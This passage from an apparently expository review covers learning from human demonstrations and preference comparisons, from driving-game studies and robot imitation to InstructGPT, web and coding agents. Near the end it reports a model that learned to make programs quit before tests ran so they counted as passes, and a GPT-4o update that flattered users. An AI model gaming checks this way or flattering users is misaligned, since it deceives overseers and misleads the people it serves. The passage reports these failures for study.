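The researchers described these rewards as dollars, and people learned them by driving the van around practice maps. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments, most of them three moves long. They could also answer "same" or "can't tell", and the researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers. Of the 143 participants, 58 scored too low on a quiz about the game. Another 35 preferred a segment in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. The researchers excluded both groups, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

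Partial return and regret often rank sequences of moves differently in this game. On plain road, three moves towards the destination have a partial return of −3 and no regret. Three moves away from it, ending on a coin, have a higher partial return of −2 but a regret of 5.

Regret predicted people's answers better than partial return did. On answers held back from fitting, the average loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 56% for the answers people gave, so even the better model left most of the variation unexplained. No model can get below 0.69 on an answer of "same", which keeps all the averages high. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, Knox and colleagues found that people still tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more.

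They then learned rewards from the answers and computed the best policy for each reward. With about 180 answers or more, both models always led to near-optimal policies, although the regret model's average return was almost always higher. With roughly 18 to 90 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often than the other model.

Partial return needed a second batch of comparisons to do this well. With only the first batch, it produced policies worse than moving at random. Both segments in each of those pairs had the same number of moves before the run ended, so the answers couldn't be used to detect a constant added to every reward. The researchers collected the second batch, with segments that ended at different times, solely to improve partial return's results.

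The policy results are weaker evidence about people than the prediction losses, because the regret model also did better on 100 simulated maps where each model learned from answers that followed its own formula. Some of its advantage therefore comes from how informative those answers are.

The study used only one map. It also taught people the reward, so it doesn't show how people judge behaviour when they have their own goals. Moves were deterministic, which makes regret identical to change in expected return. The researchers chose many pairs on which the two models disagree, so the gap in loss would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs. However, they designed the map so that the best move was hard to see from most squares, which should have made it harder for people to judge by regret.

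### Bringing people closer to a formula

If people don't answer the way an algorithm expects, researchers can change the algorithm or try to change the answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to influence the answers in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using the same delivery game. The table shows how often people preferred the segment that the target score ranks higher.

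| What the researchers changed | Target score | Control group | Changed group | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each segment's score | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | 39–42 |
| Displayed each segment's score | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | 42–43 |
| Trained people to use the score | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | 10 |
| Trained people to use the score | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | 10 |
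| Trained them, then switched games | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | 10 |
| Trained them, then switched games | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | 10 |
| Reworded the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | 9 |
| Reworded the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | 9 |

Displaying the score had the largest effect on regret, but it requires knowing the true reward, so it only tests whether people can change. Training took people through the calculation step by step and gave them feedback on practice pairs. The reworded question replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. Only the partial return wording had a clear effect.

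A developer who doesn't know the true reward would have to train people on one task and collect their judgements on another. The researchers tested whether training carries over in this way by switching to a spaceship game with different rewards. Training in partial return carried over, but training in regret did not, which they suspect was due to fatigue. People trained in regret found it harder to stay focused (2.4 versus 1.2 on a seven-point scale of difficulty) and rated themselves worse at working out the score. The control group also already agreed with regret 73% of the time, which left less room for improvement.

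The control groups provide a check on the original study. In all four, people received no encouragement, and regret matched their answers more often than partial return did.

Another experiment used a map with random tunnels, where regret and change in expected return differ. Neither reworded question significantly shifted answers towards the measure it was meant to favour. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to favour change in expected return but significantly shifted answers towards regret.

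The groups had only nine or ten people each, and the significance tests treat several hundred answers from those people as separate observations, which probably overstates the certainty. In the training experiment, the researchers also excluded people unevenly, removing one of 11 from the regret group but nine of 19 from each of the other two groups.

### Better measurement or a different question

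Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues intend these changes to affect how people express their preferences without affecting the preferences themselves. But in the training experiment, the final question also changed, and people in the partial return group had to say which path had the highest "score so far". Someone can answer that correctly while preferring the other path, and many apparently did. The group averaged 4.2 out of 7 when asked how often they agreed that the path with the higher score so far was better, compared with 6.3 for the people who had learned the regret rule.

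An algorithm can still learn from such answers if it interprets them as reports of partial return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting preferences based on both partial return and regret, because partial return shows that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while regret shows that buying the ticket was a mistake. However, a trainer who marks practice answers right or wrong needs a reward to mark them against, so on a task where people have their own priorities, the feedback could teach them the trainer's instead. These experiments couldn't detect that, because everyone had learned the same reward beforehand.

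Answers that fit the formula more closely didn't always produce a better policy either. Training people in partial return made their answers fit it much better, but the rewards learned from those answers led to comparatively poor policies. The researchers attribute this to the ambiguity of partial return. In the spaceship game, training people in regret didn't improve the fit, but the learned rewards led to near-optimal policies more often.

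People may also change their answers without any training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies by Treiman and colleagues in which people who believed they were teaching an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it a norm.

### What judges believe about the agent

Suppose a cliff road is 3 minutes faster than an inland road, and going over the edge is as bad as losing 100 minutes. An agent that never slips should take the cliff road, but one that slips over the edge on 5% of trips should take the inland road, because it would lose 5 minutes on average to save 3. A judge who sees only the first few metres of a trip therefore has to guess how well the agent drives to decide whether it chose the right road.

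Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, propose a model for such judgements that replaces the optimal advantage in the regret model with the advantage under the policy the judge imagines the agent will follow. To test whether people's beliefs about the agent affect their judgements, they showed people videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group first saw the car obey the law and overtake safely, another saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of legal drives, each with a faster car and a more cautious one.

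The researchers recruited 259 people and analysed 46 in each group after attention checks and balancing. People who saw the crash gave more cautious answers than people who saw the safe drive (p = 0.015). The effect size was a Cliff's delta of 0.31, which means that in a random pair with one person from each group, the person who saw the crash was 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious one than the less cautious one. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

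This is moderate evidence that beliefs about the agent affect comparisons. The analysis used only people's highest-confidence answers, which could have selected different pairs in different groups. The crash video might also have made people more cautious about driving in general. To address this, the researchers asked people what the car still needed to learn, and GPT-4 rated the replies after the crash video as showing more concern about safety. But people who have just watched a car crash will say it needs to learn to avoid crashes, whether or not that belief changes their later answers.

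Dandekar and colleagues also simulated the consequences in a gridworld with cliffs. When the agent moved at random half the time, comparisons from a judge who knew this led to a policy with an average return of −7.4, compared with −8.5 for a judge who assumed no random moves. When the agent moved at random only 10% of the time, the judge who assumed no random moves did better (3.1 against 1.5), so an accurate belief doesn't always lead to the better policy. When accuracy does help, the researchers recommend showing judges typical runs of the current policy before asking for comparisons. Showing only successful runs would manipulate the judges' answers.

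### Human and machine-made demonstrations

Demonstrations also raise the question of whether programs are good substitutes for people. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents with adversarial imitation, the family of methods that includes GAIL. For two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated hand, they had demonstrations from both people and trained agents.

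The best settings depended on whether a person or a machine had given the demonstrations. The best reward was the log-odds of D for machine demonstrations and −log(1 − D) for human ones, where D is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a step came from the expert. For a step that looks nothing like the expert's, with D = 0.001, the first reward is −6.9 and the second is almost zero. The researchers suspect that the milder reward works better for human demonstrations because a learner can't match a person's behaviour exactly, and heavy penalties for every difference make training harder. Human demonstrations also worked better with smaller classifiers and stronger measures against overfitting.

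Part of the difference came from the set-up. People could stop when they thought they had finished, while the agent always had to continue for 200 steps. Some of the hammering demonstrations also appear to have failed. Orsini and colleagues had just two tasks to compare, so they conclude only that testing a method solely on machine-made demonstrations may favour settings that work badly with human ones.

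A more recent comparison found a much larger difference, in favour of human demonstrations. In *SynthDemo-RL*, Kingetsu, Kurihara and colleagues (2026) trained the same pretrained robot model on 50 demonstrations for each of 29 simulated tasks. The model succeeded 97.7% of the time when trained on demonstrations from people operating the robot remotely, and 56.7% when trained on successful runs from a scripted controller.

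The scripted movements were jerkier and hit the limits of the robot's controls in 16% of frames, compared with 3% for people. On one set of ten tasks, slowing the script until it never hit the limits raised success only from 55% to 60%, compared with 98% for human demonstrations. The scripted runs on that set were about as varied as the human ones, so a lack of variety probably doesn't explain the gap. Kingetsu and colleagues suggest that the shape of the path and the way the script grasps objects may explain the rest. Reinforcement learning after the imitation stage raised average success to 96.0% without making the robot's vertical movements more human-like.

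These two results are compatible because different kinds of program produced the demonstrations. Orsini and colleagues' demonstrations came from a trained agent that chose each action from the current state, and another agent can easily copy that behavior. A script that works through a list of waypoints may depend on information the camera doesn't show, such as which waypoint comes next. Whether synthetic demonstrations are a good substitute for human ones therefore depends on how they were generated.

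### How long teaching takes

The effort of demonstrating depends heavily on the controls. In *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025), 12 students needed less practice to guide a robot arm by hand than to operate it remotely. In *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025), people using a joystick failed at least five times on average while producing ten successful demonstrations, and many blamed the joystick. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026) cites a study by Dall'Alba and Boriero in which a gamepad improved some measures of demonstration quality but took longer than guiding by hand. People who guided a robot by hand in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) reported a generally low workload, although they were under no time pressure.

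Collecting a comparison can take longer than the few seconds needed to click on a clip. Knox and colleagues paid $5 per session to match $15 an hour, which implies sessions of about 20 minutes. For the 143 people in their delivery task, that is about 48 hours for 1,812 usable answers, or 38 an hour. Ibarz and colleagues had assumed 750 an hour for Atari. The delivery sessions included instructions, practice and a quiz, so the rate would improve if each person answered more questions. Training people to use a particular score takes more time. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' payments imply sessions of about 30 minutes with this training and 15 without it.

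### Disagreement between judges

When 88% of answers favour the main road over the side street, a learner using the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 estimates that w is 5. This is right if every judge has a w of 5 and occasionally makes a mistake. But the same figure could come from judges who never make mistakes, if 88% of them have a w above 3 and the rest have a w below 3. In that case, perhaps nobody has a w of 5. Asking each judge twice would distinguish the two cases, because judges who never make mistakes would always repeat their answer, while judges who occasionally make them would repeat it only about 79% of the time.

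The data from the studies of regret can't be used to make this distinction. Knox and colleagues' 1,812 answers cover 1,245 different pairs, so most pairs have very few answers. In the training and question experiments, people in the same group judged different pairs, apart from one attention check. For language models, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Buyl and colleagues, which found that judges have a lot of freedom to interpret principles such as helpfulness and often disagree. This is a problem for methods such as SP3O, which treats the share of votes as a measure of how much better one segment is. If the votes come from different people, the share may instead measure how many of them have different priorities.

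### Where people depart from the formal models

Knox and colleagues also fitted a weight for each part of regret to the data. With the weight on partial return scaled to 1, the value of the final state had a weight of 0.94 and the value of the starting state had a weight of −0.53, whereas regret assumes 1 and −1. People therefore considered where the van ended up almost as much as regret assumes, but considered where it started only about half as much.

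As a result, people may credit a van that starts close to its destination for its position as well as its driving. If the starting position is good enough, they may usually prefer the segment with higher regret, and the proof that regret identifies the best policy no longer applies. Showing two segments that start in the same state avoids the problem, because the starting values cancel out.

The same data do not support Christiano and colleagues' assumption that a fixed share of answers is random. Adding such a share to the regret model and fitting its size to the data left the loss at 0.573. This may be because the researchers had already excluded the people most likely to click carelessly.

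A single rationality parameter β also can't describe a judge who considers travel time but forgets about pedestrians. Her answers are consistent with a w of zero, and lowering β would only treat them as more random. Merker and colleagues therefore give each feature its own β in each question and set it to zero for features they expect the judge to ignore. This works only if they guess correctly which features she ignores.

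Human demonstrations conflict most clearly with the assumption that an expert's action depends only on the current state. Orsini and colleagues note that people sometimes stop to think before they act, so the most common action in a state may be to do nothing. A learner that applies the softmax rule to each step would assign a high value to waiting in that state, even though the expert was only deciding what to do next.

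## Evidence from physical robots and language-model agents

Physical robots and deployed language models fail in ways nobody thought to simulate, such as an arm that never starts moving. Testing them is also slow, and changing only one thing at a time is hard. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) needed 17 days and 1,340 scored attempts to compare four cloned policies on a single task.

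### Four policies on one low-cost arm

The robot was an arm whose parts cost a few hundred dollars. It had to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket within 30 seconds, ignoring two red balls. One operator recorded the demonstrations by moving a second arm that the robot copied, and every policy was trained on the same sets of 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200 demonstrations. ACT and Diffusion Policy had no earlier training on robot data, while SmolVLA and π0.5 had already been trained on data from other robots. All four predict blocks of actions, which helps limit compounding error.

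| Policy | 12 demonstrations | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 3% | 28% | 45% | 93% | 88% |
| π0.5 | 40% | 70% | 68% | 75% | 73% |
| SmolVLA | 5% | 10% | 53% | 35% | 38% |
| Diffusion Policy | 0% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 40% |

ACT succeeded in 1 of 40 attempts with 12 demonstrations and 37 of 40 with 100. Wrist-camera recordings show that with 12 demonstrations, the gripper usually closed in the wrong place. With 25 or 50, it reached the ball in most attempts but often lost its grip, and with 100 it nearly always reached the ball and delivered it. The pretrained π0.5 already found the ball reliably after 25 demonstrations. Its remaining failures were mostly in grasping, and more demonstrations didn't reduce them.

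Pretraining clearly helped when demonstrations were scarce. ACT's lead at 100 and 200 demonstrations is less certain, because with 40 attempts per entry, chance could produce a gap of 15 to 18 points. Cowling trained each policy for the same number of steps however much data it had, so π0.5 saw each recorded frame about 31 times with 12 demonstrations but only twice with 200. Its success rate may have levelled off because extra demonstrations stopped helping, or because the training was too short to use them.

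Such results are noisy. When Cowling ran the same trained policy twice on the same ten arrangements of balls, the score changed by two successes on average. Two policies tested ten times each would have to differ by about six successes for luck to be an unlikely explanation.

Details of the training procedure could matter more than the data. Cowling fine-tuned π0.5 in two ways on the same demonstrations. Training a small set of added weights, equal to 0.07% of the model, gave 4 successes in 110 attempts, while training the entire part of the model that produces actions gave 130 in 200. In a small pilot, a learning rate ten times higher raised the first method from 0 to 5 successes in 10, so at the original rate it had probably learned too little from the data. Testing only that original setup would have made it seem that π0.5 didn't work on this arm.

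### A pause that stopped the arm

The arm never started moving in 282 of the 1,340 attempts. Diffusion Policy did worst when trained on the original recordings, failing to start in 106 of 110 attempts. Those recordings began with a pause, typically 2.8 seconds long, before the operator moved. After Cowling cut the pause from the same demonstrations and retrained the policy, it failed to start in only 15 of 150 attempts. (The table shows results from the trimmed recordings.) A new policy trained on the uncut recordings and tested in the same period as the retrained one still failed to start nine times out of ten, so the improvement didn't come from a change in the equipment.

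Diffusion Policy predicts 1.6 seconds of movement at a time, so for the first frames of most demonstrations, the correct prediction was to stay still the whole time. ACT predicts 3.3 seconds, which usually includes the moment when the operator starts moving, and it never froze. But π0.5 also never froze, and it predicts about as little as Diffusion Policy, so prediction length can't fully explain the freezing.

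SmolVLA, which was trained on the uncut recordings, stayed still in 94 of 200 attempts, which explains the odd pattern in its results. When it did move, it succeeded in 66% of attempts with 50 demonstrations, 61% with 100 and 71% with 200, so its ability to do the task did not really drop.

These results come from one task and one operator, who scored the attempts knowing which policy was running. A check against the recordings corrected 2% of the scores. The operator also tested the policies on different days and in different light. The finding about the pause is better supported than the ranking of the policies, because Cowling changed the suspected cause and kept the rest of the training the same.

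### Learning from the robot's own attempts

A robot that has learned from demonstrations produces new data every time it runs, but much of that data shows mistakes. Physical Intelligence, a company that develops general-purpose robot models, points out that a policy trained to copy its own past behaviour would simply keep making the same mistakes. Its method, called Recap, adds information about which actions were good. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe how it works:

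1. The robot attempts a task, and a person records whether it succeeded. An expert sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.
2. A value function learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure.
3. The system uses changes in this prediction to label each action as positive or negative.
4. The policy trains on all the demonstrations, corrections and attempts, with the label as an extra input.
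5. When the robot is working, the label is always set to positive.

Suppose the value function predicts that folding a shirt will take another 40 steps, and ten steps later it predicts another 25. The robot has got 15 steps closer in ten, so the advantage of its actions is +5. If 38 steps remained instead, the advantage would be −8. Unlike the optimal advantage, this one can be positive, because it is measured against how such attempts usually go. The label is positive if the advantage is above a threshold chosen for the task.

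Amin and colleagues always label corrections as positive, which assumes that experts correct mistakes well. They acknowledge that taking over from a moving robot is disruptive and that even experts do it inconsistently. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and rely on the robot's own attempts to improve details such as speed.

For making espresso and folding varied laundry, Recap more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate compared with the same model fine-tuned on demonstrations. On T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts each, without corrections, raised successes per hour by 50%. In another test, the robot at first often folded a shirt with the collar facing down. Two rounds of 600 attempts, without corrections or new demonstrations, raised the success rate to 97%.

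On the T-shirt task, two standard reinforcement learning methods did much worse with the same data, which is good evidence that the labels helped. Recap still required people to judge the attempts, correct some of them and reset the scene each time. The experiments don't show whether recording more demonstrations would have been a better use of their time.

Giridhar, Khandelwal and colleagues introduced Q-Planning in August 2026 in a robotics paper also called *Beyond Imitation*. The method leaves the cloned policy unchanged. The policy proposes 32 or 64 blocks of actions, and a separate value function estimates how likely each is to lead to success. The robot executes an average of the proposals, weighted toward those rated more likely to succeed. After each round of attempts, only the value function is trained on the new successes and failures.

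| Real two-armed task | Cloned policy | Q-Planning before practice | Q-Planning after 100 attempts | Cloning the successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack cups | 40% | 65% | 90% | 55% |
| Put a card in a wallet | 25% | 40% | 80% | 30% |

Here the value function learns what to avoid from failed attempts, which cloning has to discard. But the first gain, before any practice, may come partly from averaging out random errors in the proposals, because their weights hardly differ. The weights are proportional to the exponential of the estimated value, which lies between 0 and 1, so three proposals with values of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 get weights of 0.38, 0.34 and 0.28. Averaging alone can't explain the later gains, because only the value function changed between rounds.

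Q-Planning can choose only among actions that the cloned policy proposes. If the policy never succeeds at a task, the value function has no successful attempts to learn from. The method also needs a person to say whether each real attempt succeeded, although nobody has to operate the robot.

Practice is especially useful for movements that people find hard to demonstrate. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) gives the example of lining up a screwdriver with a tiny screw.

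### Using poor demonstrations and human video

Recap's labels also suggest a way to use bad demonstrations. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor model of the same name, trained on good and bad demonstrations, failed attempts and runs by robots that had practised with Recap. Each run is labelled with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot is working, the prompt specifies a fast run with a quality score of 5 and no mistakes.

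The researchers tested the labels on laundry folding. They ranked their demonstrations by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30%, the best 50%, the best 80% and all of them, with and without labels. Performance with labels kept improving as the dataset grew, even though its average quality fell, whereas adding the worse demonstrations without labels could make the model worse. Each pair of models trained on the same demonstrations, so the difference must come from the labels, apart from random variation between training runs.

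A single π0.7 model matched the separate Recap models on the espresso, box and laundry tasks. It also folded shirts with a type of robot for which it had no laundry data, succeeding 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten experienced human operators who had never folded a shirt with that robot.

Human video provides demonstrations without the need to record them on a robot. It lacks motor commands, and a hand can do things a gripper can't, but it shows what objects are for and how a task unfolds. Ai and colleagues included first-person video of people in π0.7's training data. They then gave the robot spoken instructions for loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task absent from their robot data, although similar appliances appeared in the human video and in outside datasets. They later used records of these instructions to train a second policy to give them, and the robot did about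 as well without a person coaching it.

This doesn't show how much the video contributed, because the data differed in many other ways. Ai and colleagues also admit that, with a dataset this large, they can't be sure which tasks are new to the model. In a comparison that does isolate the value of variety, removing the 20% of the robot data with the most varied tasks left the model much worse at unfamiliar short tasks than removing a random 20% did.

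Data from working robots can help as well. Weave, which makes laundry robots, added its own data to the pretraining of an earlier Physical Intelligence model. According to Physical Intelligence's website, the added data reduced repeated missed grasps per load of laundry by 42% and halved the number of times a person had to step in. Since October 2026, Physical Intelligence has let outside developers fine-tune its models on their own data.

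Other systems generate demonstrations in simulation. *MimicGen* (Mandlekar, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2023) cuts a human demonstration into parts, such as reaching for a mug and placing it on a shelf. It shifts each part to fit new object positions, replays the result in a simulator and keeps the runs that succeed. It produced more than 50,000 new demonstrations from about 200 human ones. A run that succeeds in the simulator can still be a poor example to copy, as Kingetsu and colleagues found with their scripted demonstrations.

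### Asking people to compare robots

Preference comparisons are less common than demonstrations in work with physical robots. A long task can go well in one respect and badly in another, which makes it hard to say which of two runs is better. For example, one robot might move a slice of toast with its gripper instead of the spatula, which is unhygienic, while another uses the spatula but drops the toast. People may disagree about which run is better overall but agree about which was cleaner.

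In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) let people name the qualities they want to compare. For each pair of runs, a person might judge hygiene, speed and smoothness separately. The researchers use the Bradley–Terry model to fit a reward model to these judgements, with the name of the quality as an input. They then train the policy on all the recorded runs, with each run's scores for each quality as inputs, and set those inputs to high scores when they run the policy.

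This method beat the next best one by an average of 38 percentage points on four real tasks, including plating toast and setting a table. Each method had 20 attempts per task, so luck is unlikely to explain a gap this large. One of the competing methods used the same kind of policy training but relied only on judgments of which run was better overall.

More information may explain part of the gain. In the toast task, people compared 295 pairs and made about 1,477 judgements, or five per pair. Torne and colleagues controlled for this in simulation by giving the single-question method as many judgements as their own. In a task of moving two objects, success was then 84% against 79%, within the margin of error. In a task of placing a nut on a peg, their method completed about 60% more placements in the same time.

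The peg task also shows why keeping the qualities separate can help. The recorded runs were fast on the left peg but always slow on the right one. When the researchers asked for the right peg and high speed, the policy placed the nut there faster than in any recorded run. The policy trained on overall preferences did not learn to do this.

People can also explain in words what a demonstration was meant to show. *Teaching Robots What Really Matters* (Bild, 2026) describes FLEX, a system from researchers at MIT and New York University. If someone tells a robot not to spill coffee on a laptop, a language model adds the laptop to the features the robot considers and extends the rule to other electronics. It can also remove a feature that doesn't matter, such as a nearby bowl. Twelve people who tried FLEX rated it above the alternatives, but they were watching simulated robots.

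### How language models came to use both kinds of data

Language-model developers combined demonstrations and comparisons on a large scale several years ago. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI trained it in three stages:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the model learned to reproduce them from about 13,000 examples. This is called supervised fine-tuning, and it is behavioural cloning in which each action is the next piece of text.
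2. For about 33,000 other prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. A reward model learned from every pair in each ranking, so a ranking of nine answers gave 36 comparisons.
3. Reinforcement learning trained the model to write answers that the reward model scored highly, with a KL penalty for moving too far from the first stage.

People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Training a reward model and then applying reinforcement learning also improved on supervised fine-tuning alone. However, the contractors who compared answers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so the reward model learned an average of their views.

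After one pass through the written answers in the first stage, the model became worse at predicting answers that the researchers had held back. Yet with further passes, both the reward model and human judges scored the model's own answers more highly. As in the studies of causal confusion, accuracy on recorded demonstrations poorly predicted performance.

Developers have since changed every stage, and many now replace the second and third stages with direct preference optimisation. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced human comparisons of harmful answers with those of a language model given a written list of principles. This makes comparisons cheap to collect, but any mistakes or biases in the judging model pass into the reward.

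For mathematics and code, a program can often check the result. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason without supervised fine-tuning. Its reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and in the right format. Its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. The developers therefore began training the main R1 model on a few thousand readable worked solutions. They also used reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, which a simple program can't check.

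An automatic check can still reward the wrong behaviour. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that trained on programming tasks and learned to make the program quit before the tests ran, which the system counted as a pass. A person who compared that code with an honest attempt would probably have noticed the trick, but nobody could read every attempt in a large training run.

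### Training on demonstrations and comparisons together

InstructGPT used contractors' written answers to train the policy and rankings to train the reward model, so the reward model learned nothing directly from the written answers. *Joint Reward and Policy Learning with Demonstrations and Human Feedback Improves Alignment* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) fits a single reward to both kinds of data. The method alternates between improving the policy under the current reward and updating the reward. Each reward update raises the reward of demonstrated answers relative to the policy's own answers, and of preferred answers relative to rejected ones.

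In the van example, preference comparisons can compensate for a weakness in demonstrations. Suppose a driver takes the main road on all ten of her trips. Fitting w to these trips alone would push the estimate up without limit. She also compares the main road with the side street ten times and prefers the main road nine times, which alone would give an estimate of 5.2. Fitting both kinds of data together with β = 1 gives about 6, because the one comparison favoring the side street keeps the estimate finite.

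Li and colleagues report that their method outperformed the usual sequence in experiments with language models and simulated robots, especially when good comparisons were scarce. This fits the simulation results on combining feedback, where demonstrations helped most when they supplied information missing from the other data. However, like LEOPARD, the method assumes that the demonstrations are better than the learner's own attempts. That assumption was reasonable for early language models, but a current model may write a better answer than the contractor.

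### Agents that browse, click and write code

A chatbot produces a single answer that a person can read and judge, but an agent that uses a web browser or edits software may take dozens of actions before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded.

OpenAI trained an early language-model agent, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), on both demonstrations and comparisons. People answered questions using a text-based browser, and a language model was cloned from their behavior by learning to imitate about 6,000 recordings of their searches, clicks and quotations. People then made about 21,500 comparisons of finished answers with their sources, which were used to train a reward model. When the clone produced 64 answers and the reward model selected the one it scored highest, people preferred that answer to a single answer from the clone 68% of the time. When the agent was instead trained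 on the reward with reinforcement learning, people preferred its answers to the clone's 58% of the time.

The best version's answers also beat the human demonstrators' answers in 56% of comparisons. The comparisons included no labels for which searches were useful, so the agent had to learn that from the demonstrations or from the quality of the final answer.

*Agent Q* (Putta, Mills and colleagues, 2024) generates preference comparisons between individual steps without human labels. The agent explores several actions on a web page and estimates which are more likely to lead to success. Direct preference optimisation then makes the agent more likely to choose the actions it rated higher. On a restaurant booking task, training on one day of data raised a model's success rate from 18.6% to 81.7%. Letting the agent also explore alternatives while it worked raised the rate to 95.4%. The method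 requires a site where the agent can safely try an action and undo it, which rules out sending an email or making a payment.

For programming, the demonstrations often come from stronger models. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 491 successful attempts to fix software problems. The share of problems it solved on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test, rose from 7.0% to 20.6%. The researchers also trained a second model to judge attempts. As in Q-Planning, the judging model learned from both successes and failures, while the policy copied only successes. When the second model chose the best of 16 attempts, the share of problems solved rose to 32.0%.

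People still provide demonstrations of ordinary computer use. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recorded people's screens, clicks and typing on about 22,600 tasks across three operating systems. The recordings didn't include people's reasons for their actions, so a language model added written reasoning to each step. The largest model in the original release completed 34.8% of the tasks on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use. Agents have improved much since these papers, so the scores are useful mainly for comparing training methods.

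### Failures in use and how far their causes can be found

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model most ChatGPT users had. The updated model flattered people, encouraged their anger, and supported impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Users may give a thumbs-up to a pleasing reply even if it gives bad advice, so a learner that treats the rating as a measure of the advice's quality has the wrong model of how users rate replies.

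OpenAI released the model after it did well in automatic evaluations and users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the other results. None of the tests it used to decide on a release specifically measured flattery.

Withdrawing the update showed that something in it had caused the problem, but not which part. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately. To measure the effect of the ratings, OpenAI would have to train the same update without the ratings and compare the two models. Cowling's experiment with the pause made this kind of comparison, as did the work on laundry models with and without labels. Companies rarely publish such comparisons for products in use, where the users, their requests and the rest of the system may also change from week to week.

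Even a controlled experiment can mislead if it measures too narrow a range of behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) trained older versions of Anthropic's Claude models in several ways to reduce misbehaviour. Training on example cases similar to those in a test improved the model's score on that test but not its behaviour in separate audits, so the test alone would have given a misleading picture of how much the model had learned. Training the model to advise people about their ethical dilemmas carried over further, reducing its misbehaviour to about zero in a test where the model itself faced fictional dilemmas. Training on documents that explained how Claude should behave and why, and on stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped.
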